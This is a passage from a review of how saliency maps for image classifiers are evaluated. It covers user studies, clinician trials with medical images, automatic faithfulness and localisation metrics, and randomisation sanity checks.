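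Balayn and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not say whether their participants needed explanations at all. Sixt and colleagues tested this directly, though with explanations other than saliency maps. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks and distinguished by the position of the legs. They also made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue when the legs were ambiguous, and linked the shape of the blocks to the class. They confirmed, by changing one feature at a time, that the network responded in a consistent direction to legs, colour and block shape, but not to background or posture.

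One group saw the baseline, a grid of 50 pictures sorted into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. Another group saw counterfactuals, versions of a picture altered to move the network's score gradually from one class to the other. A third saw concepts that a program had found in the network, illustrated by pictures with the matching regions highlighted. Of 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers. They judged whether each of five features was relevant to the network, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

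| What people saw | All five features | Legs | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted pictures overall. They helped people find the colour bias but also caused false alarms. The background changed slightly along with the animal, and twelve people took this as evidence that the background mattered.

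The failure of the concepts is relevant to saliency maps because both formats highlight regions and so can't separate overlapping features such as colour and shape. One participant complained about this. Sixt and colleagues designed the pictures to be hard for saliency maps in the same way, but they did not test the maps. Overlapping features alone also don't explain why four in five people in the concept group wrongly thought the background was relevant.

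The colour bias was also hard to find because it was only a tendency, and people who expected every picture to fit the rule usually missed it. Planted cues that decide nearly every answer, like the dog backgrounds, may therefore make fault-finding look easier than it is. *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier study with 30 participants and the same kind of animals, found that 43% noticed a colour bias from example pictures alone. Tong and Kagal (2020) found that explanations of image classifiers were a poor guide to how strongly a model was biased.

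### The horse photographs

Although these results are mixed, saliency maps have exposed real shortcuts in some cases. The best known is the PASCAL VOC classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* reports that about 20% of the horse pictures carried such a mark, usually along the bottom or in the bottom left corner. The classifier recognised one of the horses only when the watermark was present, which supports the evidence from the map.

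That classifier was not a CNN, but *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) found that a VGG-16 trained on the same collection also relied on the watermark. The researchers used a version of LRP that produces a range of maps reflecting uncertainty about the network's weights. The watermark in a horse picture stood out even in a map that kept only the most dependable relevance. However, the researchers were looking for the watermark, so this is another case in which maps revealed a cue that was already known.

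The original case is better evidence about unknown cues because nobody had suspected the watermark. It shows that a map can help someone find an unsuspected fault.

A single case can't establish how often people find faults this way. If a hundred developers examined maps of faulty classifiers and three found the fault, the literature might report those three successes and omit the other 97 attempts. Such reports also leave out false alarms, which the maps of the sound dog classifier would have encouraged. The people who found the watermark were researchers who specialised in these maps, so their success is weak evidence that an ordinary developer would find such a fault.

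A case report also lacks a comparison. Someone who sorted the horse photographs by the classifier's score, as in Sixt and colleagues' grid, might have noticed the same watermark without a saliency map. Sixt and colleagues suspect that people often find real biases just by looking at a model's output. They cite Twitter's image-cropping tool, whose users discovered that it favoured white people over people of colour. This single case can't show how many biases users have missed.

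## Studies with doctors reading medical images

Many saliency methods are meant to help doctors. Studies with doctors reading scans come closest to application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels, because they involve real users with a real task. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems that read medical images. Of these studies, 23 appeared in 2025. In 37 of the 51, the explanations were saliency maps or other scores for the importance of inputs, and Grad-CAM was the most common method.

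Most of the studies are small, with a median of 10 participants. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 76% |
| Clinicians trusted the AI more | 33 | 73% |
| Clinicians made better decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Clinicians were better protected from wrong AI answers | 6 | 33% |

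The figure for decisions looks encouraging, but many of these studies did not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer.

### What the map adds to the answer

A doctor who sees a saliency map usually sees the AI's answer too, and the answer alone may improve the diagnosis. To measure what the map adds, researchers have to compare doctors' accuracy with both to their accuracy with the answer alone. Jin and colleagues did this in 2024 with 35 neurosurgeons, who graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Ud Din and colleagues report accuracies of 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5% for the three conditions.

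The prediction raised the surgeons' accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and the map raised it by another 0.8, which was not a significant improvement. If every surgeon read every scan, 0.8 points is about seven more correct readings out of 875. Even this may overstate the map's benefit, because the surgeons always saw the map last, after they had already seen the scans twice. Of the changes the surgeons made in response to the maps, 31% were wrong.

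Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless list this study among the 23 that found better decisions, because overall accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. Their criteria allow a comparison with no AI, so the 68% in the table partly measures how useful the AI's answers were.

Other studies with doctors have no condition in which the doctors see only the network's answer. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors to about one, and they read about 25% faster. But reading the same images a second time could by itself make them faster and more accurate. A map centred on a suspicious spot also shows that the network found something there, so part of the benefit may come from knowing the network's answer.

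In *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT*, ten readers looked for an unusually bright artery, a sign of a clot in the brain. With help from a model, their average score rose from 0.72 to 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper presents this as support for the regions the model highlighted, but gives no separate result for readers who had the model's answer without the highlighting. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive care doctors looked for air around the lungs on chest X-rays, then immediately saw the AI's maps and recorded a final diagnosis. This study also did not test doctors who had the AI's answer without the maps.

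Two further studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review measured the effect of adding a map to an AI's answer, and neither found a benefit. Natali and colleagues added coloured saliency maps to the AI predictions shown to 16 orthopaedists, but the maps did not improve the doctors' accuracy. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI system for breast cancer. The clinicians were less accurate with maps of the tumour's location than with the simplest version of the AI's advice. They also found the more detailed explanations harder to understand, and their trust did not change.

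Results across medicine are more mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affect performance, some of which did not use images. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

The best-known positive result comes from Sayres and colleagues (2019), who tested Integrated Gradients with ophthalmologists grading diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes). According to *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, ophthalmologists who had both the network's predictions and the maps were more accurate than unassisted experts. They were also more accurate than "the model predictions alone". This phrase could mean either the network working by itself or doctors who saw its predictions without maps, and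 only a comparison with those doctors would isolate the effect of the maps.

The assistance slowed the ophthalmologists down at first, but they became faster with experience. The assistance also made them less accurate for patients without retinopathy. This may be because a saliency map usually marks something even on a healthy retina, and a doctor may mistake the mark for a sign of disease.

### When the AI is wrong

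Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. They recruited doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 people to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

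According to Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research*, the clinicians first read two vignettes without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) gives their accuracy without AI as 73%.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased model lowered accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them. The explanations prevented at most a small part of the harm. The standard model with explanations raised accuracy by just over four points compared with no AI, so this gain includes the effect of seeing the model's answer.

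The explanations gave clinicians a fair chance to notice that the models were biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations showed the models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This didn't help, perhaps partly because a clinician who sees a mark on a bone can't tell from it that the model is responding to bone density.

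Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in a study of 92 radiologists who made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. According to Ud Din and colleagues, neither saliency maps alone nor maps with numerical information reduced over-reliance on incorrect AI suggestions. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so faults in a particular saliency method cannot account for the result.

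Explanations can also change how doctors respond to correct advice. In 2022, a study had 220 American doctors read chest X-rays with advice from a fictional AI tool called ChestAId. Radiologists prepared the advice and explanations to imitate a good AI system. Each doctor read eight cases, six with correct advice and two with incorrect. One group saw local explanations, which were boxes around the relevant parts of the X-ray. The other saw global explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

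| Explanation | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The boxes led to significantly better diagnoses when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the two groups did not differ significantly, although two such cases per doctor may have been too few to detect a difference. Doctors with boxes also spent less time considering the advice and were quicker to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. That would explain why the boxes helped when the advice was right, and it resembles how maps made some lay users more ready to accept answers. The doctors seem to have been unaware of this effect, because they did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful.

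The benefit of boxes also depended on the doctors' specialty, so a result for one group may not apply to another. When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes than with typical examples only if ChestAId reported low confidence, while doctors from internal and emergency medicine did better with boxes only if it reported high confidence.

All the advice in this experiment came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation. Real saliency maps might also work less well than these boxes. A box drawn by a radiologist is neater than most saliency maps, and these boxes were deliberately more precise when ChestAId reported high confidence.

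### Maps that find the disease

Researchers can also test whether a map marks the diseased part of an image. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists located disease on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest when the diseased area was small or had a complicated shape.

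A saliency map can locate disease well even when the model's answer is wrong. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* includes a mammogram on which 62.9% of the human readers identified a cancer. The AI's saliency map overlapped the cancer, but the AI gave the case a probability score of only 0.087. This map would pass a test of location, yet a doctor using the system would have seen the right place marked beside a score suggesting that there was probably no cancer.

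Even when the AI is right, a mark on the diseased area may not help the doctor reading the image. If a radiologist has already noticed a spot, a map that marks the same spot gives her no new evidence about whether it is cancer. A map is more likely to help if she would otherwise have overlooked the spot. Location scores don't distinguish between these situations because they measure only how closely the map matches the diseased area.

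These scores also leave out healthy patients, who have no diseased area for the map to match. A method could therefore locate every tumour accurately and still cause false alarms by marking harmless tissue.

### What an expert's approval is worth

In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 cancer imaging studies that used explanations, published from 2017 to 2024. They found that 178 of the studies, about half, did not validate the explanations at all. Of the other 193, 104 relied on experts or users, 74 used a mixture of approaches, 10 used quantitative metrics, and 8 checked the explanations against clinical knowledge. These categories overlap slightly.

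Expert validation often means that doctors look at maps and say whether they make sense. In 21 of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, researchers collected only such judgements or other opinions and did not measure whether the explanations changed a diagnosis. Similarly, five of the 14 studies covered in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* reached only the lowest, qualitative level of evaluation.

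*PulmoX-Net* introduces a network for chest X-rays and checks its saliency maps with clinicians, with strengths and weaknesses typical of such checks. The clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. They judged that 93% of the maps focused at least partly on the lungs or chest and that 95% corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality. They also found that 9% highlighted visible artefacts, which could be a sign that the network uses spurious cues.

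All 100 maps came from images that the network had classified correctly, so the review didn't test whether the maps would help a doctor notice the network's mistakes. The 93% figure is also easy to achieve, because a placebo map that always marked the middle of the chest would probably match it.

A saliency map's plausibility can be misleading. If a network relies on a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful map will mark the tag. A doctor would rightly call that map implausible, but it would be far more useful to her than one that marked the lungs.

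A diagnosis test is stronger than a plausibility check because the doctor has to use the map to make a decision. A map can score highly for plausibility just by matching what the doctor already knows about the image. The diagnosis test measures whether the doctor is right more often with the map and the AI's answer than with the answer alone.

Doctors' opinions of their own understanding are not reliable either. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of AI output. Trust ratings have a similar problem, because they don't show whether clinicians trusted the right answers. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* covers seven studies of medical images, four of which found that explanations were associated with higher trust.

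Expert opinion is more informative when researchers ask which errors an explanation exposes. In the interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists discussed three kinds of explanation for an AI system that determines how far a cancer has spread. One kind let them verify individual lesions and catch mistakes about them, but not check how the system had arrived at the stage. An experiment could test this claim by planting errors both in individual lesions and in how the system arrives at the stage.

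### Similar cases and medical concepts

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and medical concepts help clinicians more than saliency maps do. Three studies of prostate MRI offer some support. In the first, ten radiologists rated saliency maps poorly, mainly because the maps located lesions inaccurately. A companion study, also with ten radiologists, found no improvement in detecting lesions. In the third, seven radiologists scored lesions more accurately when they used interactive explanations based on medical concepts. The groups were small and the designs differed, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason for the different results.

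The evidence for example-based explanations is also limited. Mertes and colleagues compared LIME and LRP maps with counterfactual images, in the study that Ud Din and colleagues consider the most rigorous. The counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the 118 participants were not medical experts, so the result is weak evidence about clinicians. Cabitza and colleagues found that showing similar cases to 16 clinicians raised their diagnostic accuracy slightly, from 78.8% to 80.9%.

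### From vignettes to hospitals

Vignettes allow a fair comparison because researchers can give everyone similar cases and control when the AI is wrong. But they can't show whether a busy doctor would look at the map. A doctor reading a vignette can't examine the patient again, order another scan or ask a colleague, and her mistakes harm nobody. The researchers decide how often the AI is wrong. Half of the AI predictions that Jabbour and colleagues showed came from a biased model, while a quarter of ChestAId's advice was incorrect. Doctors might rely on a system more, or less, after using it for months and seeing how often it fails.

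Studies that use real patients' scans still have these limits. *PancDS in Real-World Practice* describes a study in which nine radiologists read 110 CT cases from routine care. The "real-world practice" in the title refers to the source of the data, but the radiologists worked in a controlled setting. The researchers also selected equal numbers of two conditions, a mix that a hospital would be unlikely to see.

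Only four of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review took place in clinical practice or conditions close to it. In one of them, Carlile and colleagues (2020) introduced a network with Grad-CAM maps in an emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses, even though the network was accurate. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that doctors at three centres graded narrowing of the carotid artery significantly more accurately when they used an explainable system.

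Neither result shows whether the map itself helped. Physicians in the emergency department received the prediction and the map together, so that study tested the whole system. The improvement in grading arteries could also have come entirely from the system's answers. Ud Din and colleagues do not describe any of the four studies as comparing the same system with and without its explanations.

Such a comparison requires a system that doctors use, and few research systems reach clinical use. Fotopoulos and colleagues found that 45 of the 371 cancer imaging studies reported integrating the model into software that supports clinical decisions, and that few of these systems were deployed in clinics. Regulatory approval doesn't guarantee that a device has been tested with users. They cite a review of more than 900 AI medical devices approved in the United States, most of them for radiology. Among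 those with available documentation, only 5% had undergone prospective testing, which follows new cases as they arise, and 8% had been tested with a person working with the AI.

Ud Din and colleagues also found no study that followed clinicians over time, so it is unknown whether doctors learn to recognise misleading maps, stop looking at the maps after a few weeks or come to depend on them. Almost no research has examined effects on patients. Even when a map improves a diagnosis in an experiment, there is no direct evidence that the patient would receive better treatment.

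## Tests without participants, and whether they can replace them

An automatic metric scores a saliency map without anyone looking at it. Most either measure faithfulness, by checking whether the class score depends on the pixels the map marks, or compare the map with the object's position in the picture. These metrics could replace user studies only if their scores predicted what people can do with the maps.

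### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion metric tests whether removing the marked pixels changes the classifier's answer. A program ranks the pixels by their value on the map, removes the highest-ranked ones first and records the class probability after each step. Suppose the probability of "train" is 0.9 for the intact picture, 0.5 with 25% of the pixels removed, 0.2 with 50%, 0.1 with 75% and 0 with all of them gone. The score is the area under this curve. To calculate it, the program averages the probabilities at the two ends of each step and multiplies by the width of the step:

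0.25 × (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.3125

A smaller area is better because it means the probability fell quickly. If another map of the same picture produced 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, its area would be 0.5375. Scores for different pictures or networks are harder to compare. If every probability in the first example were half as large, the area would also be half as large, even though the map ranked the pixels in the same order.

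Insertion works in the opposite direction: the program starts with a blurred copy of the picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. The two metrics can disagree about the same map. If either of two headlights is enough for the network to recognise a train, a map that marks only one of them will do well on insertion, because the network recognises the train once that headlight is restored, but badly on deletion, because the other headlight is still there.

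Both metrics track the probability of a single class. Elisha and colleagues object that such metrics can't show whether a map explains why the network chose one class over a similar one. A map that marks a husky's whole head may get a good deletion score even though the head is equally good evidence for several other breeds. One of the researchers' own metrics instead measures the gap between the probabilities of two classes as the marked pixels are removed.

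### What replaces the removed pixels

The program has to replace the pixels it removes, and the choice of replacement can change which method scores best. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested this with a CNN trained on CIFAR-10 in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They compared four saliency methods with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness without access to the network and therefore produces a placebo map.

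Each map's score was the average drop in probability as the program removed up to 100 pixels, most important first. Gradient times input scored best when the program replaced pixels with the average colour of the whole collection, and SHAP scored best when it used random colours. Plain gradients tied with deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, in the average-colour test but beat it in the random-colour test.

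The reason seems to be that average colour does not fully erase an edge. If the program paints over the outline of a frog in one colour, the outline loses contrast but stays in place, and the network can still use it, whereas random colours break it up.

Tomsett and colleagues also removed the least important pixels first, a test in which a good map should keep the probability high. The ranking reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input doing worst. Edge-like maps leave large areas of even colour unmarked, and painting over those areas removes little that the network needs. A placebo map can therefore get a top score on a metric meant to measure faithfulness.

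The rankings also changed from picture to picture. Tomsett and colleagues measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree only by chance. Researchers often consider rankings unreliable when alpha is below 0.65. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 when the edge detector was excluded. A method with the best average score may therefore produce a poor map for the picture a user cares about.

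These results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) also found, on the Imagenette pictures, that the choice of replacement for the removed parts can matter. But Elisha and colleagues found the same trends with black, blurred and noisy replacements. One possible reason is that they removed between 10% and 90% of each picture, while Tomsett and colleagues stopped at about 10%. The replacement may matter less once most of a picture is gone. Nobody can tell in advance whether the replacement will matter, so a single deletion score with one type of replacement is weak evidence.

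### Removing pixels and retraining

Whatever fills the removed pixels, the probability may fall because the network has never seen such damaged pictures. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to deal with this problem. ROAR computes a saliency map for every training picture, removes the pixels marked as most important, and trains a new network with the same design and starting weights on the damaged pictures. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the maps marked pixels that carried useful information.

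The new network has been trained on damaged pictures, so the damage alone should no longer lower its accuracy. But ROAR then measures what a different network can learn. Suppose the original network recognises trains only by their rails, and the maps correctly mark the rails. With the rails removed, the new network can learn to recognise locomotives instead and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the correct maps a bad score.

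ROAR also requires retraining the network from scratch for every method and every fraction of pixels removed, and it scores methods overall, not individual maps. Tomsett and colleagues left it out of their comparison for these reasons.

### Does the map mark the object?

Other metrics compare the map with human annotations of where the object is. In the pointing game, a map counts as a hit if its highest value lies on the object, and a method's score is its share of hits. In the energy pointing game, the score is the fraction of the map's total value that falls inside the boxes drawn around the object.

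A stricter metric divides the area the map and the box share by the area they cover together. If a map marks 400 pixels, the box contains 600, and 300 pixels are in both, the overlap is 300 / (400 + 600 − 300) = 0.43. The score depends on the threshold chosen for counting a pixel as marked.

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, replaced the bounding box with human judgments. Ten online workers per picture outlined the areas that best represented the object, and pixels included by more workers counted for more. The benchmark covers 1,000 pictures from PASCAL VOC and 100 from ImageNet. Unlike a box, it can distinguish a map that marks a cat's face from one that marks its flank.

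None of these scores measures faithfulness, as Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge about their own. They also trimmed the workers' outlines to the exact shape of the object, so anything a map marks in the background counts as an error. A placebo map centred on a train would therefore score higher than a faithful map of a network that relies on the rails.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) set the more modest goal of testing whether a map depends on the network at all.

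In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. After each step, they computed a new map of the same picture and compared it with the original map. The random weights soon erase what the network has learned, so a map that explains that learning should change. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can't have learned what a class looks like, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

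Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every layer of the network was random. The crisp outlines in these maps come largely from the photograph, and Adebayo and colleagues show that an edge detector produces very similar images.

A small network shows how this can happen. It applies one 3 × 3 filter to the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The derivative at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine units around that pixel are active. In an area of even colour, every pixel has the same pattern of active units and therefore the same derivative. At an edge the pattern changes, so the map shows an outline, whatever the weights are.

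Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps of a small bird still showed its shape after many of the network's layers had been randomised, because both methods multiply by the input image. But the signs of the values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A viewer who sees only the magnitude of each value would notice little difference between the maps from a trained network and those from a randomised one.

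Even the clear verdicts depend somewhat on the measure of similarity. By one common measure, which compares the local structure of two images, Grad-CAM's maps of ImageNet pictures stayed about as similar to the original maps as the maps from the two methods that failed did.

### Are the randomisation tests sound?

Researchers still use these tests, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but disagree about how to interpret the results. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of pictures distorts the result. If a picture contains a single handwritten digit on an empty background, the map for a trained network should mark the digit, but the digit is also the only thing a random network can respond to, so the two maps will look alike however good the method is. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that many ImageNet pictures,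 with one object in the centre, have the same problem.

They therefore designed tasks where the correct map is known and a random network should not produce it. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to classify the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided backpropagation passed because it marked only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for a random one. It also passed on a task that involved detecting whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.

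This shows that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the network, but it doesn't remove all doubt about the method. The evidence consists mostly of example maps, and the network had learned to disregard one half of every picture. In the photograph of a cat and a dog described earlier, the network could recognize both animals, and guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for each. A user with ordinary photographs is much more likely to be in that situation. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude, rightly it seems, that when researchers choose the tasks carefully, the test may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from mediocre ones.

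*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version of the test that randomizes weights starting at the output. During the early steps, the lower layers still have their trained filters, and a feature map that responds strongly to the picture may still strongly influence the output through the random weights above it. If so, some similarity between the saliency maps before and after randomization is legitimate. Ranking methods by how much their maps change would be a mistake, because a method that returned new random noise every time would rank first.

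Despite the dispute, the test is still useful for its basic purpose. If a map of an ordinary photograph stays the same when every weight in the network is random, it can't be evidence about what the network learned.

### What a complete map cannot settle

Supporters of Integrated Gradients and SHAP often rely on axioms instead of tests. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a map with the same value at every pixel satisfies several popular axioms. The completeness axiom requires a map's values to add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this property can make a method less reliable for some questions.

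Suppose a score depends only on the brightness of one patch. The score is 0.2 at the baseline's brightness of 0 and 0.5 at the photograph's brightness of 0.5. Completeness then fixes the patch's value at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The value would be 0.3 whether the score was rising, falling or flat around a brightness of 0.5, so a reader can't infer from it that a brighter patch would raise the score.

The theorem generalises this example. For any behaviour near the photograph and any value for the patch, some model has both. A person who sees only the value therefore can't reliably tell one behaviour from another. If she tries to detect reliance on a watermark, for example, her guaranteed rate of correct alarms is no higher than her worst rate of false alarms, and she could get the same guarantee by guessing.

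The result depends on several assumptions:

- The method is complete and also linear, which means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the value it would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP qualify.
- The feature can vary around its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the person is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in the chosen way near the photograph and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Networks with ReLUs are flexible enough.

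The theorem does not cover simple models, such as a weighted sum, or plain gradients, which give the correct answer for sufficiently small changes.

The theorem may not matter for the networks people train, because it concerns the worst case among all possible models, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with ten trained networks for each dataset. For images, they changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the maps predicted the effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, but so did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME.

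The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments support the pessimistic reading only for single pixels. People looking at a saliency map usually think about regions, such as a face or a watermark, and regions may be easier to get right than single pixels.

A person also sees the photograph and knows something about trains, so she may predict the network's output better than the map alone would allow, but that improvement comes from the photograph and her own knowledge. For specific questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to change the feature many times and run the model on each version. For example, one can test whether a classifier relies on a watermark by removing the watermark and running the classifier again.

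### Seven metrics and 166 people

There is little evidence that metrics predict human performance. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations close to zero between scores for how well the maps marked the object and people's accuracy, and Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness was at best weakly related to how much the maps helped. Kares and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with three saliency methods, seven metrics and questions about both trust and performance.

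The participants were graduates in information and communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. The final sample had 168 people, and the main analyses include 166. The classifier was a ResNet-50, and the pictures came from 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, participants saw three pictures with their maps. They estimated what percentage of the class the network classified correctly, then predicted which of six more pictures it would get right. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction and trust.

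The monotonicity metric measures whether the probability rises in line with the map's values as the program inserts pixels. Average sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the picture changes slightly. Entropy and sparseness both measure how concise a map is.

| Measure | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | lower | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
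| Wrong predictions | lower | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | higher | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | higher | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Insertion | higher | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Monotonicity | higher | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Sparseness | lower | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Entropy | lower | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Average sensitivity | lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
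| Energy pointing game | higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods. People shown Grad-CAM explanations estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than people shown LIME explanations. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics, while Grad-CAM scored best on insertion. Choosing the method that scored best on the most metrics would therefore have led to the wrong one for these users.

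The differences between the groups were small, with Grad-CAM ahead by two or three percentage points. Part of that lead may come from how the maps were displayed. Kares and colleagues laid the Grad-CAM maps over a clear copy of the photograph and LIME's over a faint copy, and showed guided backpropagation's with no photograph behind them, though everyone could also see the original above the map.

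A more serious weakness is that nobody did the task without maps, so the study can't show that even Grad-CAM helped. If the network classified about three-quarters of the pictures correctly, roughly ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet as a whole, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about 25% of the time, compared with 37% for people with Grad-CAM. Another reason for doubt is that people with guided backpropagation, whose maps barely depend on the network's weights in ordinary photographs, did no worse than people with LIME.

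Kares and colleagues then checked within each method whether people estimated accuracy better for the classes whose maps had better scores. Of 21 combinations of metric and method, 12 showed a significant association, but in seven of those, better scores went with worse estimates. Examples include insertion scores for LIME maps and monotonicity scores for guided backpropagation maps. Deletion and the energy pointing game were the only metrics whose significant associations all linked better scores with better estimates.

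Two of the seven associations that run in the wrong direction may do so because Kares and colleagues misinterpreted sparseness. They treat a low value as concise, but their figures suggest that a high value is. Guided backpropagation is the most concise method by entropy and Grad-CAM the least, and sparseness puts the three methods in the same order if a high value means concise. With that reading, guided backpropagation scores best on five metrics, and seven of the 12 associations run in the expected direction.

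The associations are fragile because they rest on only 12 classes. The analysis accounts for differences between participants but not between classes, so it treats hundreds of estimates of the same few classes as separate evidence. If people badly misjudged one or two classes for reasons unrelated to the maps, any metric with unusual values for those classes would appear to matter. The study gives no good reason to replace participants with deletion or the pointing game, but it is too small to show that no metric could replace them.

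### Ruling maps out

Automatic tests are most useful before researchers recruit anyone. If a method's maps don't change when the network's weights are randomised, they can't show people what the network has learned, and a program can check this in an afternoon. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that methods that fail the randomisation tests had done well on other metrics, so these tests are still worth running on a method with a good deletion score.

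Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing one, because even a faithful map may not help anyone predict the network's next answer or notice its next mistake. Baer and colleagues found that reducing faithfulness clearly affected people's predictions only when the reduction was large. Researchers therefore have good reason to discard a plainly unfaithful map, but hardly any reason to prefer one method over another because its deletion score is 0.02 lower.

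## What a user evaluation would need to show

Müller's review is the broadest record of how saliency maps affect people's performance. It covers 68 user studies from 52 publications between 2016 and early 2024. In 47 of them, researchers compared performance with maps to a no-map baseline.

| Outcome compared with no maps | Studies reporting it (of 47) |
|---|---|
| No effect | 33 (70%) |
| Benefit | 26 (55%) |
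| Cost | 14 (30%) |

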